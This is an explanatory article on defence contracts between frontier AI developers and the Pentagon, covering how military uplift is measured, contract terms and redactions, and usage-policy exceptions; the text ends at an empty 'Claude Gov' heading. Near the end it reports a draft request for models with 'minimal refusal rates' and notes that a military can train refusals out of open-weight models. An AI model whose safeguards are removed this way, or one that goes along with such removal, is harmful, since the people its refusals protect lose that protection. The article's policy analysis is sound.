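# Defence contracts of frontier AI developers and the assessment of military uplift

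## What military uplift is and why the seller's view of it matters

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. Their models are general-purpose, so the same one can draft documents, write software, sift reports and propose plans. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues argue in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) that the gap between civilian and military uses of such technology is unusually small. Armed forces have become customers. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) hired all four companies to prototype AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision. By May 2026 it had approved the AI of eight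 technology companies for its classified networks, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

Frontier AI developers with defence contracts also decide which dangers of their models to test for, and they publish the findings. A company that measures the military capability it sells has a stake in the result. How much readers can trust its findings depends on what it measures, what it compares the result with, and whether anyone else can check.

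Military uplift is the military capability that a person, force or state gains from an AI model, beyond what it would have with its other tools.

### Measuring the gain

Uplift is performance on a task with the model minus performance on the same task with the best other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to harmful acts, counting only the increase in a user's ability to do harm beyond what search engines, open documents and ordinary software already allow. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio, the performance of a person with AI divided by the performance of a person without it, so that 1.0 means no gain. A ratio lets researchers compare tasks scored in different units. It becomes infinite when the unaided person scores zero, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that someone can now do something they previously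 could not. An armed force can usually do a staff task without the model, given more people and time, so the difference is often easier to interpret for military purposes.

Staff planning is a useful example of military uplift because militaries are buying models for it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists a contract for Thunderforge, a pilot that gave language-model agents to the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe for wargaming and theatre-level planning. In autumn 2025 the US Air Force ran an experiment in Las Vegas called DASH 3, in which American, Canadian and British personnel and a set of AI tools worked on the same kinds of problem, such as where to send aircraft after damage to their home base. They produced "courses of action", which are outline plans that fit the commander's intent. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports on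 behalf of the Air Force unit concerned that people took about 19 minutes and assessors judged 48 per cent of their plans viable, while the tools took under a minute and the best of them reached 97 per cent.

The apparent uplift is 49 percentage points of quality and about 18 minutes. The Air Force also described the machines as up to 90 per cent faster, which would put their time at about two minutes and does not quite match its other figures. Both the human and machine results need closer scrutiny. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, told the trade press that the organisers had deliberately pushed participants outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. Most of them knew air operations but had to handle problems from other fields, which lowers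 the human score of 48 per cent. The company whose software scored 97 per cent had reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written briefing into a form the software could process, and nobody added those hours to the machine's time.

Uplift also depends on what else the staff could have used. Suppose, for illustration, that the same officers would have produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time with planning software they already own and a freely downloadable AI model. The uplift from the new tool would then fall from 49 points to 17, even though the tool itself had not changed.

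DASH 3 also left out the condition that matters most in practice, people working with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for at least three conditions: people alone with their usual tools, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The published results compare people with machines, but a headquarters would use the two together. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the outputs as roughly 80 per cent solutions and a good foundation to build on. Officers might repair such plans or approve bad ones, so the true uplift could be higher or lower than 49 points.

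Software can also speed up planning without improving the plans. Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* reports that in the previous round, DASH 2, the software answered in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with about the same accuracy. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that a general put the speed advantage at around 400 times but conceded that some of the plans would not work. People still have to weed out the unworkable plans, so checking takes up part of the time saved.

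Researchers and companies define "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) surveys how the term is used and finds that the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from access to AI, that the British government's AI safety institute ties uplift to bad actors and harmful tasks, and that OpenAI has used the term for the change from one model version to the next. Many published danger thresholds also do not specify whether the human in the comparison already has an AI assistant. The baseline matters because a developer that measures each model against its predecessor could report a modest gain every time while the total gain over several years grew very large.

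### Capability, uplift and use

Much of the evidence offered for military uplift measures something else, such as raw capability, which is what a model can do by itself. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) describes how faculty at the college gave four commercial models the oral examination that its senior officers take. The test took place in early 2026, and all four models passed. Anthropic's Claude averaged an A and the others a B+. There were few examiners, and they knew they were questioning machines. Even a flawless version of the exercise would not measure uplift, because no officer took the examination first without a model and then with one.

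Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) acknowledges the same gap, stating that "we do not measure uplift directly". It tested several models on simulated intelligence and engineering tasks, and the scores still show how much the apparent uplift depends on what a model is compared with. In one test, the models had to estimate where the anonymous author of a week's social media posts lived. Always guessing New York gave a median error of 727 km. Anthropic's best model was off by 20 km, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, by 26 km. Anthropic's model was therefore about 700 km more accurate than guessing New York, but only 6 km more accurate than the free model. Anthropic suspects that the privacy limits it built into the test narrowed the differences between scores. With photographs instead of text,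 Anthropic's model was off by 37 km and Kimi K3 by 385 km, so the advantage over the free model was large.

Adoption figures show how many people use a tool, but not whether they do their jobs better with it. The Pentagon counted 1.3 million personnel on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, in the first five months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work*. Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform built largely by the software company Palantir, had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* extrapolates from Palantir's claimed growth rate to roughly 80,000 a year later. Capable tools can also go unused. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use, and drafting a course of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable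 plan. *AI and International Security* (2026), by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI, reports the view of Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, that military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process" and less on the technology.

The most quoted figure in this area mixes all three. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. The figure describes real work by a real headquarters, but so much else changed over those two decades that the comparison cannot isolate what any AI model contributed.

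### Who receives the gain

A hundredfold saving in staff is a selling point when it benefits one's own army, but Anthropic found a similar, less welcome saving in a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the unit once employed many teams of analysts but had shrunk to a single office, which used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said in an interview for Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing much about whom governments target.

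A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, merge spreadsheets and draft tenders. This was ordinary office automation, except that it was partly intended to get around European trade controls. In another case, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. Anthropic defines uplift in such cases as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. A quartermaster or a network defender could use the same measures and count the result as a benefit.

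The same government can be a legitimate customer for one task and a danger in another, so dividing customers into friends and foes is not enough. In *The Business of Military AI*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh and Ayoub (2026) argue that using models to collect and analyse Americans' personal data on a large scale would conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches. Software that sorts a foreign army's communications could also sort those of citizens. A test score therefore cannot show whether an uplift is good or bad, because that depends on who gets the model, for which task and under what legal limits.

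### Weights, rules and classified networks

A model consists of its weights, the numbers set by training, of which there can be trillions. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) explains that engineers cannot tell what the system will do by reading the weights, which is why developers have to test models. Whoever holds the weights can run the model on their own machines and modify it. Developers of closed models keep the weights and let customers send requests to the model, so they can watch for misuse and cut off accounts. They can do this only for their own models. Klein told Axios that some banned or frustrated users had moved to open models. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform, which the authorities ended up running locally with other models.

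A usage policy is the set of rules a developer publishes for its customers. Anthropic's policy, for example, forbids weapons design and non-consensual surveillance, and the company enforces it by using automatic filters and closing accounts. The Pentagon wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted by Toh and Ayoub.

A risk framework binds the developer itself. It states which dangerous capabilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues quote three such commitments. OpenAI's covers help for novices who want to create biological threats, Anthropic's covers help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Google's covers major cyber attacks. None of the three would apply to a model that helped a general staff plan twice as well.

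Classified networks are separate government systems for secret information, and researchers without clearance cannot observe what a model does on them. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 6 handles data up to secret, the middle of the three main US classifications, and Level 7 is a semi-official label for something above that. Even the military finds it awkward to run experiments on classified networks. DASH 3 used unclassified stand-ins for real performance data because certifying new software for the real systems might have taken months.

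### From a test to a decision

The seller knows things about a model that nobody else does, because it holds the weights, can test before release, and sees how customers on its own service behave. Pruet and colleagues compare AI companies to the nuclear scientists on whose technical advice Cold War deterrence policy relied. The comparison is a little generous to the companies, since those scientists were not competing for customers. CNAS points out that developers are competing for market share, with hundreds of billions of dollars in valuation at stake, and that outsiders can hardly judge whether a developer does enough to keep its models pursuing the intended goals. Outsiders have the same difficulty judging measurements of uplift. The buyer may not know better either. Toh and Ayoub doubt that the Pentagon always gets the data it would need to check proprietary systems, and they find that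 Congress and the public often lack even basic facts about these systems.

For a measurement of uplift to change anything, people must choose what to test, run the test, see the result, and have the power to act on it. In its September 2026 work, Anthropic filled all four roles, at least in part.

- **Choosing the test.** Anthropic looked beyond the well-studied dangers of cyber attack and biology to intelligence work and conventional arms. A defence customer can enter here by paying for the very capability in question, which gives the developer a reason to list it as a feature and leave it off the list of dangers.
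- **Running the test.** Anthropic used simulations and public or synthetic data, which fall well short of a working headquarters. A defence customer can enter as the owner of the officers, data and networks that a realistic trial needs, or as the tester itself.
- **Seeing the result.** Anthropic published its scores, including the unflattering comparison with a free rival. A defence customer can enter by classifying a finding, so that only people with clearance learn of it.
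- **Acting on it.** Anthropic closed accounts and added filters after it had caught people misusing Claude for weapons work, though the operator of one banned reselling platform, in a separate biology case, was back within days. A defence customer can enter as part of the government that could restrict a model's sale or export, while wanting the same model for its own forces.

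## The defence deals and what the contracts require

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited both "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The Intercept (2024) reported that week that the company had quietly deleted the ban on military use. OpenAI kept a rule against developing weapons, but the Pentagon could now become a customer for most other purposes. According to Fortune (2024), it emerged a week later that the company was already working on software projects for the Pentagon.

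That November, Meta made an exception to its ban on military uses of Llama, its family of freely downloadable models, for US defence and national security agencies and their contractors. In the same month, Anthropic joined with Palantir and Amazon Web Services to put Claude on secure government systems, for what R&D World describes as data analysis and decision support. In December OpenAI and Anduril, a weapons maker, agreed to use OpenAI's models in systems that defend against drones.

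These arrangements separate the developer from the soldier or analyst who uses the model to different degrees. Claude reached classified networks inside Palantir's software, which put Palantir between Anthropic and the user. OpenAI's models were to become one component of Anduril's products. Meta gives away its model weights and cannot see how they are used afterwards. In all three cases, the developer would have had to rely on others to find out what its model added.

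In 2018, after its staff protested against Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that grew into the present Maven system, Google promised not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was "to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". It dropped that promise, along with one on surveillance, in February 2025, and five months later it had a Pentagon agreement for frontier AI.

### Four agreements with a $200 million ceiling

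The buyer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which promotes the use of data and AI across the armed forces. OpenAI's award came first and appears in the War Department's daily bulletin, *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). DefenseScoop reported the next day that an official had hinted at awards to other companies. Anthropic, Google and xAI followed on 14 July.

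xAI almost certainly signed its contract through a San Francisco company called AIQ Phase LLC. The War Department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) lists AIQ Phase alongside Anthropic and Google's public-sector arm but does not mention xAI. On the same day, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

The $200 million that press reports usually gave as the value of each contract is a ceiling. At signing, the Pentagon obligated, or legally committed, $1,999,998 to each company, about 1 per cent of the ceiling. That is just under $8 million for all four companies, out of a possible $800 million. According to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, the office would reach the larger sum only if it exercised every option on all four agreements, which it was not obliged to do.

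Later records suggest that the visible spending stayed low for some time. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, still listed about $2 million for OpenAI's award. An amendment had by then moved the end date from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised the award's potential value by one dollar. HigherGov also lists a lesser-known one-year agreement between OpenAI and US Cyber Command for "AI platform training", worth $3.5 million, all of it committed in October 2025. A public database would probably miss classified spending, and money can also reach a developer through Palantir or a cloud company, so the $2 million is better read as a minimum.

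Even the full ceiling was small compared with the companies' other income. OpenAI reported annualised revenue of $10 billion in June 2025, so $200 million spread over two years would have added about 1 per cent. If the awards gave the companies a reason to please the Pentagon, it was mostly the prospect of further government business. OpenAI and xAI both launched business units for government customers alongside their awards. Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, reports that xAI announced at the same time that it had joined the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue from which federal agencies can buy.

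### Other transactions

The bulletins describe each of the four deals as a "fixed amount, prototype, other transaction agreement". An other transaction is a federal agreement that is neither an ordinary procurement contract nor a grant. Congress let the Pentagon make such agreements so that it could work with companies that avoid government business because of the paperwork. "Fixed amount" means that the government pays agreed sums for agreed results, whatever the work costs the company.

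The statute limits prototype agreements to projects that bear directly on the effectiveness of defence personnel or on improving military equipment. The legal basis for these agreements is therefore a gain in military capability, even when the work is administrative, such as filling in forms.

Most of the rules for ordinary defence purchases, including the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook, do not apply to other transactions. The company does not have to certify its cost data, and the two sides can freely negotiate patent and data rights that would otherwise follow standard terms. HigherGov lists both the OpenAI agreement and AIQ Phase as exempt from the Cost Accounting Standards, the government's rules for how contractors record costs, and as requiring no subcontracting plan. Losing bidders also have fewer ways to challenge an award. Criminal law and the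 rules against leaking bid information still apply, and the Pentagon must still use competition as far as practicable.

One missing rule that matters a good deal for measuring uplift is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's requirement that contracting officers look for organisational conflicts of interest, where a contractor's other interests could bias its advice or give it an unfair advantage. Under an other transaction, officers do not have to check for these conflicts unless the agreement requires it. The Pentagon can add an equivalent clause, but the terms made public so far from the four agreements do not include one. Under the same agreements, the companies are to advise on military AI strategy, the kind of work the conflict rules were written to cover.

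This form of agreement also gives the first companies an advantage over later ones. If the Pentagon held a competition for the prototype and the company completed the prototype, the Pentagon may award it a production contract without a second competition. For example, the bulletin that announced OpenAI's award also announced a contract of up to $96 million for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting and technology contractor, to install and maintain wireless networks for the Navy's civilian mariners. Booz Allen had no competing bidder, because the contract fell under the exception for work that follows a prototype.

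Accounts differ on how much competition there was for the AI awards. HigherGov records both the OpenAI and the AIQ Phase agreements as "full and open". But *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's “Grok* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, quotes a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" after the office had been considering other companies for months. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he was a government employee, and what work xAI was to do. The two accounts could both be true, because an office can publish an open call and then choose among the replies with much more freedom than the ordinary rules allow. The CDAO presented the awards as proof that defence buying could keep pace with new technology.

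### GenAI.mil

The prototype agreements paid for development, but most defence staff have encountered the models on a separate platform, GenAI.mil. It opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, to a potential audience of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials promised to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok soon. ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August 2026, but a dispute over usage limits kept Claude off the platform.

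The platform runs at Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified information and is one step below the classified levels. According to the Pentagon's announcement, ChatGPT Mil supports document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. A person familiar with OpenAI's side of the project gave Vincent the example of filling out travel forms. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), describes the rollout as a push to bring AI deeper into everyday military work.

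Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The War Department announced in May 2026 that the platform's 1.3 million users had entered "tens of millions" of prompts and set up hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Even 99 million prompts would average about 76 per person, fewer than one per working day, so many of those users must have tried the platform only a few times. Regular use seems to have become more common by September, when *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly user count well above the earlier five-month total. The May announcement also credited the platform with "cutting many tasks from months to days". This is a claim of very large uplift, but the announcement did not list the tasks or include a comparison group.

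### The classified networks

Claude was the first of the four companies' models to be used on classified material, through Palantir. In early 2026 the Pentagon sought to extend the prototype agreements to its classified networks and fell out with Anthropic over the terms. OpenAI signed an agreement on 27 February. The Pentagon reached a deal with xAI for Grok at about the same time, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*. It later reached one with Google.

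On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to deploy their AI on classified networks, and it added an eighth, Oracle, within hours. The first seven were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which had taken over xAI. Some of the companies mainly train models, some mainly rent out computing power, and NVIDIA mainly sells chips. Reflection is a start-up that NVIDIA backs. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had learned that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner" and wanted both open and proprietary models.

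Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that, according to a spokesperson, some companies in the announcement were already under contract while others were still settling details. The Pentagon gave no starting dates and did not disclose what it would pay, if anything. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) adds that it was unclear which companies had full authorisation to operate on the networks. The stated purpose was "lawful operational use", and that wording affects what a developer can refuse.

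Lauren Kahn, an analyst at CSET and a former Pentagon adviser, welcomed the agreements as long overdue. She expected much of the benefit to come from dull work such as formatting talking points and filling out rigid forms, and she wanted users to have several models so they could compare answers. She thought the agreements would have little effect at scale until the Pentagon trained people against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. If she is right, the same contract could produce very different amounts of uplift in two headquarters, depending on how well their staff are trained.

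By September the Pentagon was close to moving the last of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and aimed to finish by October. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models were also under way.

### What the contract papers contain

Most of what is publicly known about the terms comes from a lawsuit. The Intercept, working with Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, on the four agreements. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes and quotes these documents. The Intercept has a competing interest because it has a copyright suit against OpenAI, but the contract language it quotes comes from government files.

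All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The areas named include warfighting, military intelligence, logistics and automated decision-making. Each contract also anticipates the "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The models were therefore to change in response to military use, so a test of the commercial version might not describe the version a military command eventually uses.

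All four agreements include a clause on sharing information in both directions. The companies may receive data sets for testing models on defence tasks, briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI. In return, they give the Pentagon feedback on its AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform, current or likely future applications, and where the technology is heading. The companies also agreed to forecast the risks of upcoming models. The Pentagon can use these briefings and forecasts to learn about capabilities before the public does.

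The test data may be the most useful item on that list. Realistic military tasks are hard to obtain, and Anthropic had to do without them in its September 2026 tests. A developer with the Pentagon's own benchmarks could get much closer to a real measurement of uplift, but it would have them only as a contractor and would probably need the customer's consent to publish the result. The clause also only permits the companies to receive these items, and the papers don't show how much they received.

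The contracts also require engineers and policy experts from all four companies to take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis and decide what they would do. The companies must also give briefings at technical meetings. Google has to lead seminars on the responsible use of AI as well. It also briefs the Pentagon, in both classified and open sessions, on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries", which makes it one of the Pentagon's sources on the threat that its own products are meant to counter.

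OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 goes further by providing for company engineers to work inside the military and help government staff install and use the system. It allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings" that include combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region of the world. These engineers would be well placed to notice whether the model helps, but their own work would be part of the reason it does. An embedded engineer could prepare data for the model every day, as the best-scoring company did for DASH 3, and anyone who compared a headquarters before and after it adopted the model would credit the model with the engineer's work.

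Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and military conflict at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers seemed to be the first to spell out the extent of this collaboration. In her reading, engineers are working in lockstep with the military on systems for "surveillance, targeting, and killing". The quoted clauses are stronger evidence of close collaboration than of those purposes. They mention intelligence analysis and autonomous systems, which could include targeting, but the relevant passages are either blacked out or too general to tell.

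### Redactions and missing documents

The government added deliverables as the project grew but redacted their descriptions, citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality. Deliverables are what the customer pays for in a fixed-amount agreement, so readers can learn the general aim of the work but little about what the Pentagon ordered after the first year began.

Two further redactions cover the passages most relevant to testing and control. The government blacked out all the text of the "System Oversight" section in the OpenAI amendment of 27 February. The section could describe monitoring by OpenAI, monitoring by the Pentagon, or the conditions under which either could switch the system off. The difference matters because a supplier that does no monitoring may know very little about how a military uses its model. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's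 chief executive, whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed schoolchildren on the first day of the Iran war, he did not know.

The second redaction covers the text under the heading "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models". An earlier document, which The Intercept also obtained, has the same section unredacted and defines these models as having "minimal refusal rates". According to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), OpenAI and the Pentagon both maintained that the earlier document was a draft and that the signed contract did not contain the phrase. A government lawyer promised to supply the correct version but gave no date.

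Several papers are missing, including that corrected version, an amendment the two sides signed on 6 February. In September 2026, The Intercept was still waiting for the other contractors' classified-network agreements. It found no oversight section in any of the xAI or Google papers, but most of those papers come from the earlier prototype stage, so the absence is weak evidence that the two companies accepted less oversight than OpenAI. The lawsuit has so far produced papers from four deals, which do not include the May 2026 agreements with Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection.

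The companies have not supplied the missing details themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in March 2026 that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a further contract change. The Intercept (2026) noted that outsiders could not tell whether the contract contained that promise. Katrina Mulligan, who leads OpenAI's national security work, had first offered a fuller explanation of the terms and then told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." Anthropic, Google and xAI did not answer The Intercept's questions about their contracts.

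### What the two sides say the deals are for

The Pentagon has been fairly open about why it wants AI. The CDAO wanted AI agents for "a variety of mission areas", and Doug Matty, then its head, listed warfighting first among the uses, ahead of intelligence and office systems. By May 2026 the department was speaking of an "AI-first fighting force". Graham reports that in September its top AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". Evidence of large uplift would give the department a reason to buy more.

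The companies have tended to put the civilian-sounding uses first. When OpenAI announced its agreement in June 2025, it began with health care for service members and their families, better handling of purchasing data, and cyber defence, and added that every use had to comply with its usage policies. The bulletin entry for the same agreement refers to "warfighting and enterprise domains". Kelly (2025), in *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract*, describes deploying "innovative technology across the defense ecosystem". These descriptions may all be accurate, if incomplete. A contract with a broad purpose and redacted deliverables leaves each party free to emphasise the uses it prefers.

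Anthropic's announcement in July 2025 was more specific. The company planned to identify where frontier AI could help the Pentagon most and then build prototypes "fine-tuned on DOD data", meaning trained further on the military's own material. It would also help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI, and exchange performance data and feedback from operations. Anthropic argued that democracies had to keep a technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. It presented its safety testing and strict usage policies as qualifications for the work, which made its safety staff's knowledge of AI's dangers part of the sales pitch.

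After the February 2026 deal, OpenAI also said that the Pentagon planned to set up a working group of frontier developers, cloud companies and the Pentagon's own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities, privacy and national security. An OpenAI spokesperson later told The Intercept that the company's tools support legitimate national security work, including cyber defence, and that the signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons.

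### Britain, France and China

Other governments have made comparable deals, though far fewer of the documents are public. Britain's Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract with Google Cloud in 2025, mainly for secure cloud computing, with AI tools included. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to models from Mistral AI, a Paris company, on infrastructure under French control. This arrangement makes the state less dependent on its supplier than the Pentagon was when Claude was the only such model on its classified networks, but it also leaves the supplier less able to monitor what the state does.

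China's armed forces may not need a contract with a developer to use its models. In 2024 researchers with ties to the People's Liberation Army described an intelligence tool they had built on Meta's Llama, months before Meta opened the same models to American agencies. Chinese military procurement notices have since named DeepSeek, a domestic developer that publishes its models' weights. A unit can download such a model, or buy a system built on it from a local supplier, and the developer may never learn it has a military user.

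## Exceptions to usage rules and models built for governments

A developer that sells a closed model to a military has to reconcile the sale with rules it wrote for the general public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to build or run software for targeting, fire control or engagement, and lists "battlefield management" among the banned ways of tracking people. Yet during the war with Iran, Maven used Claude and other tools to propose targets, rank them and match weapons to them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026). The usage-policy exception makes such sales possible. It is a contract term that lets a chosen government customer do something the policy forbids to others.

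### How an exception works

Anthropic described its exceptions in June 2024, when it put two Claude 3 models on Amazon's cloud services for US intelligence agencies and other government users. The exceptions allowed "carefully selected government agencies" to use its models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. Anthropic's examples were fighting human trafficking, exposing covert influence and sabotage campaigns, and spotting military preparations early enough for diplomats to respond. Anthropic kept its bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons.

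An intelligence analyst might ask Claude to go through intercepted messages and work out who runs a sabotage network. For an ordinary customer, this would count as tracking people without their consent, and Anthropic could close the account. The exception allows it if Anthropic has approved the agency, the intelligence is foreign and the law authorises the work. If the analyst asked for help with a warhead, the general ban would still apply. The boundary is not always clear, because working out which units have moved and where they are now can warn of an attack but is also a first step in choosing what to bomb.

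The 2024 exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, the grade in Anthropic's risk framework for models that do not yet give meaningful help with catastrophic weapons beyond what a search engine would give. This limit capped uplift for biological or nuclear weapons. It did not cap uplift for intelligence work, so a model could have doubled the speed of an agency's analysts and stayed at level 2. The limit was also bound to exclude more models as they improved. The exception clause in Anthropic's current policy does not mention safety levels.

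That clause lets the company tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if, "in Anthropic's judgment", the contract terms and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the harms. It requires no outside review and sets no test that the safeguards must pass. The company knows the model best, which is a reason to leave the decision with it, but it also gets the revenue if it decides that the safeguards are good enough. Outsiders seldom see its reasons or even the terms. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found it unclear how far developers' partnership agreements altered their published rules. Anthropic's 2024 announcement was fairly informative by comparison.

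### From one opening to two bans

By October 2025 Anthropic was planning to allow four more uses for customers such as the Pentagon, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Customers would be able to conduct cyber operations with Claude Gov, its model for governments, as long as a person stayed in the loop; until then they had used Claude only for tasks such as analysing threats. Claude would also make recommendations about foreign intelligence instead of just analysing it, and would produce military content such as war games and training materials. Finally, customers would be able to explore possible future uses in sandboxes, which are closed test environments. An agency could use a sandbox to measure what a model adds to a task before anyone relied on it.

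Axios attributed this to one unnamed source, and the company did not comment. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in court the following March, suggests that the cyber change went ahead at least in part, because it lists software projects for "offensive and defensive cyber operations" among Claude's defence applications. This evidence is inconclusive, since writing software for an attack is not quite the same as conducting one.

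The bigger change was to what the contract allowed by default. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage policy and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to most of this but held out for bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The talks later collapsed over those two bans. Under the 2024 terms, the policy's bans applied unless the contract lifted them, whereas Anthropic's new offer would have allowed nearly every lawful use unless the contract ruled it out. An evaluator could have drawn up a sensible list of tasks to test for the 2024 exception, which covered a few kinds of intelligence analysis, but the later offer would have covered almost anything an army lawfully does.

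Accounts differ on the terms in force between those two points. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also banned "lethal" or "kinetic" military applications. Such a ban would be hard to reconcile with Claude's role in Maven. The complaint stresses only the two bans and lists support for military operations among Claude's uses. It also confirms that a government-specific addendum to the usage policy lets agencies analyse lawfully collected foreign intelligence, much as the 2024 text did.

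### What the other developers allow

OpenAI, Google and xAI have each accepted a lawful-use clause, which lets the military use a model for any purpose the law permits. xAI's clause covers any purpose the Pentagon "deems" lawful, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. An earlier version of xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited the public from developing biological or chemical weapons or critically harming human life. American law already forbids developing those weapons, but armed forces may lawfully inflict critical harm on human life, so the clause allows a use that the public rule prohibited.

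OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) barred customers from automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. Gizmodo noted that the company's rule against "unauthorized monitoring" of people might allow legal monitoring. OpenAI's classified-network contract of February 2026 similarly ties its limits to existing law. One clause, for example, bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so relaxing them later would not loosen its limits.

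Google's April 2026 agreement for classified work allows "any lawful government purpose", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). CGTN (2026), citing the news site The Information, quotes a passage saying the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The agreement gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the passage on surveillance and weapons "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Fortune (2026).

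Turner also objected to a less conspicuous term that requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's claim to keep "full discretion" over its own. This difference probably matters more for military uplift than the wording on permitted uses, because the three companies permit roughly the same things on paper, while the filters determine which of those things a soldier can get the model to do.

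Meta's November 2024 exception to its usage rules could grant only permission, because Meta gives away Llama's weights. A military customer can train the refusals out of the model without asking anyone.

### Claude Gov

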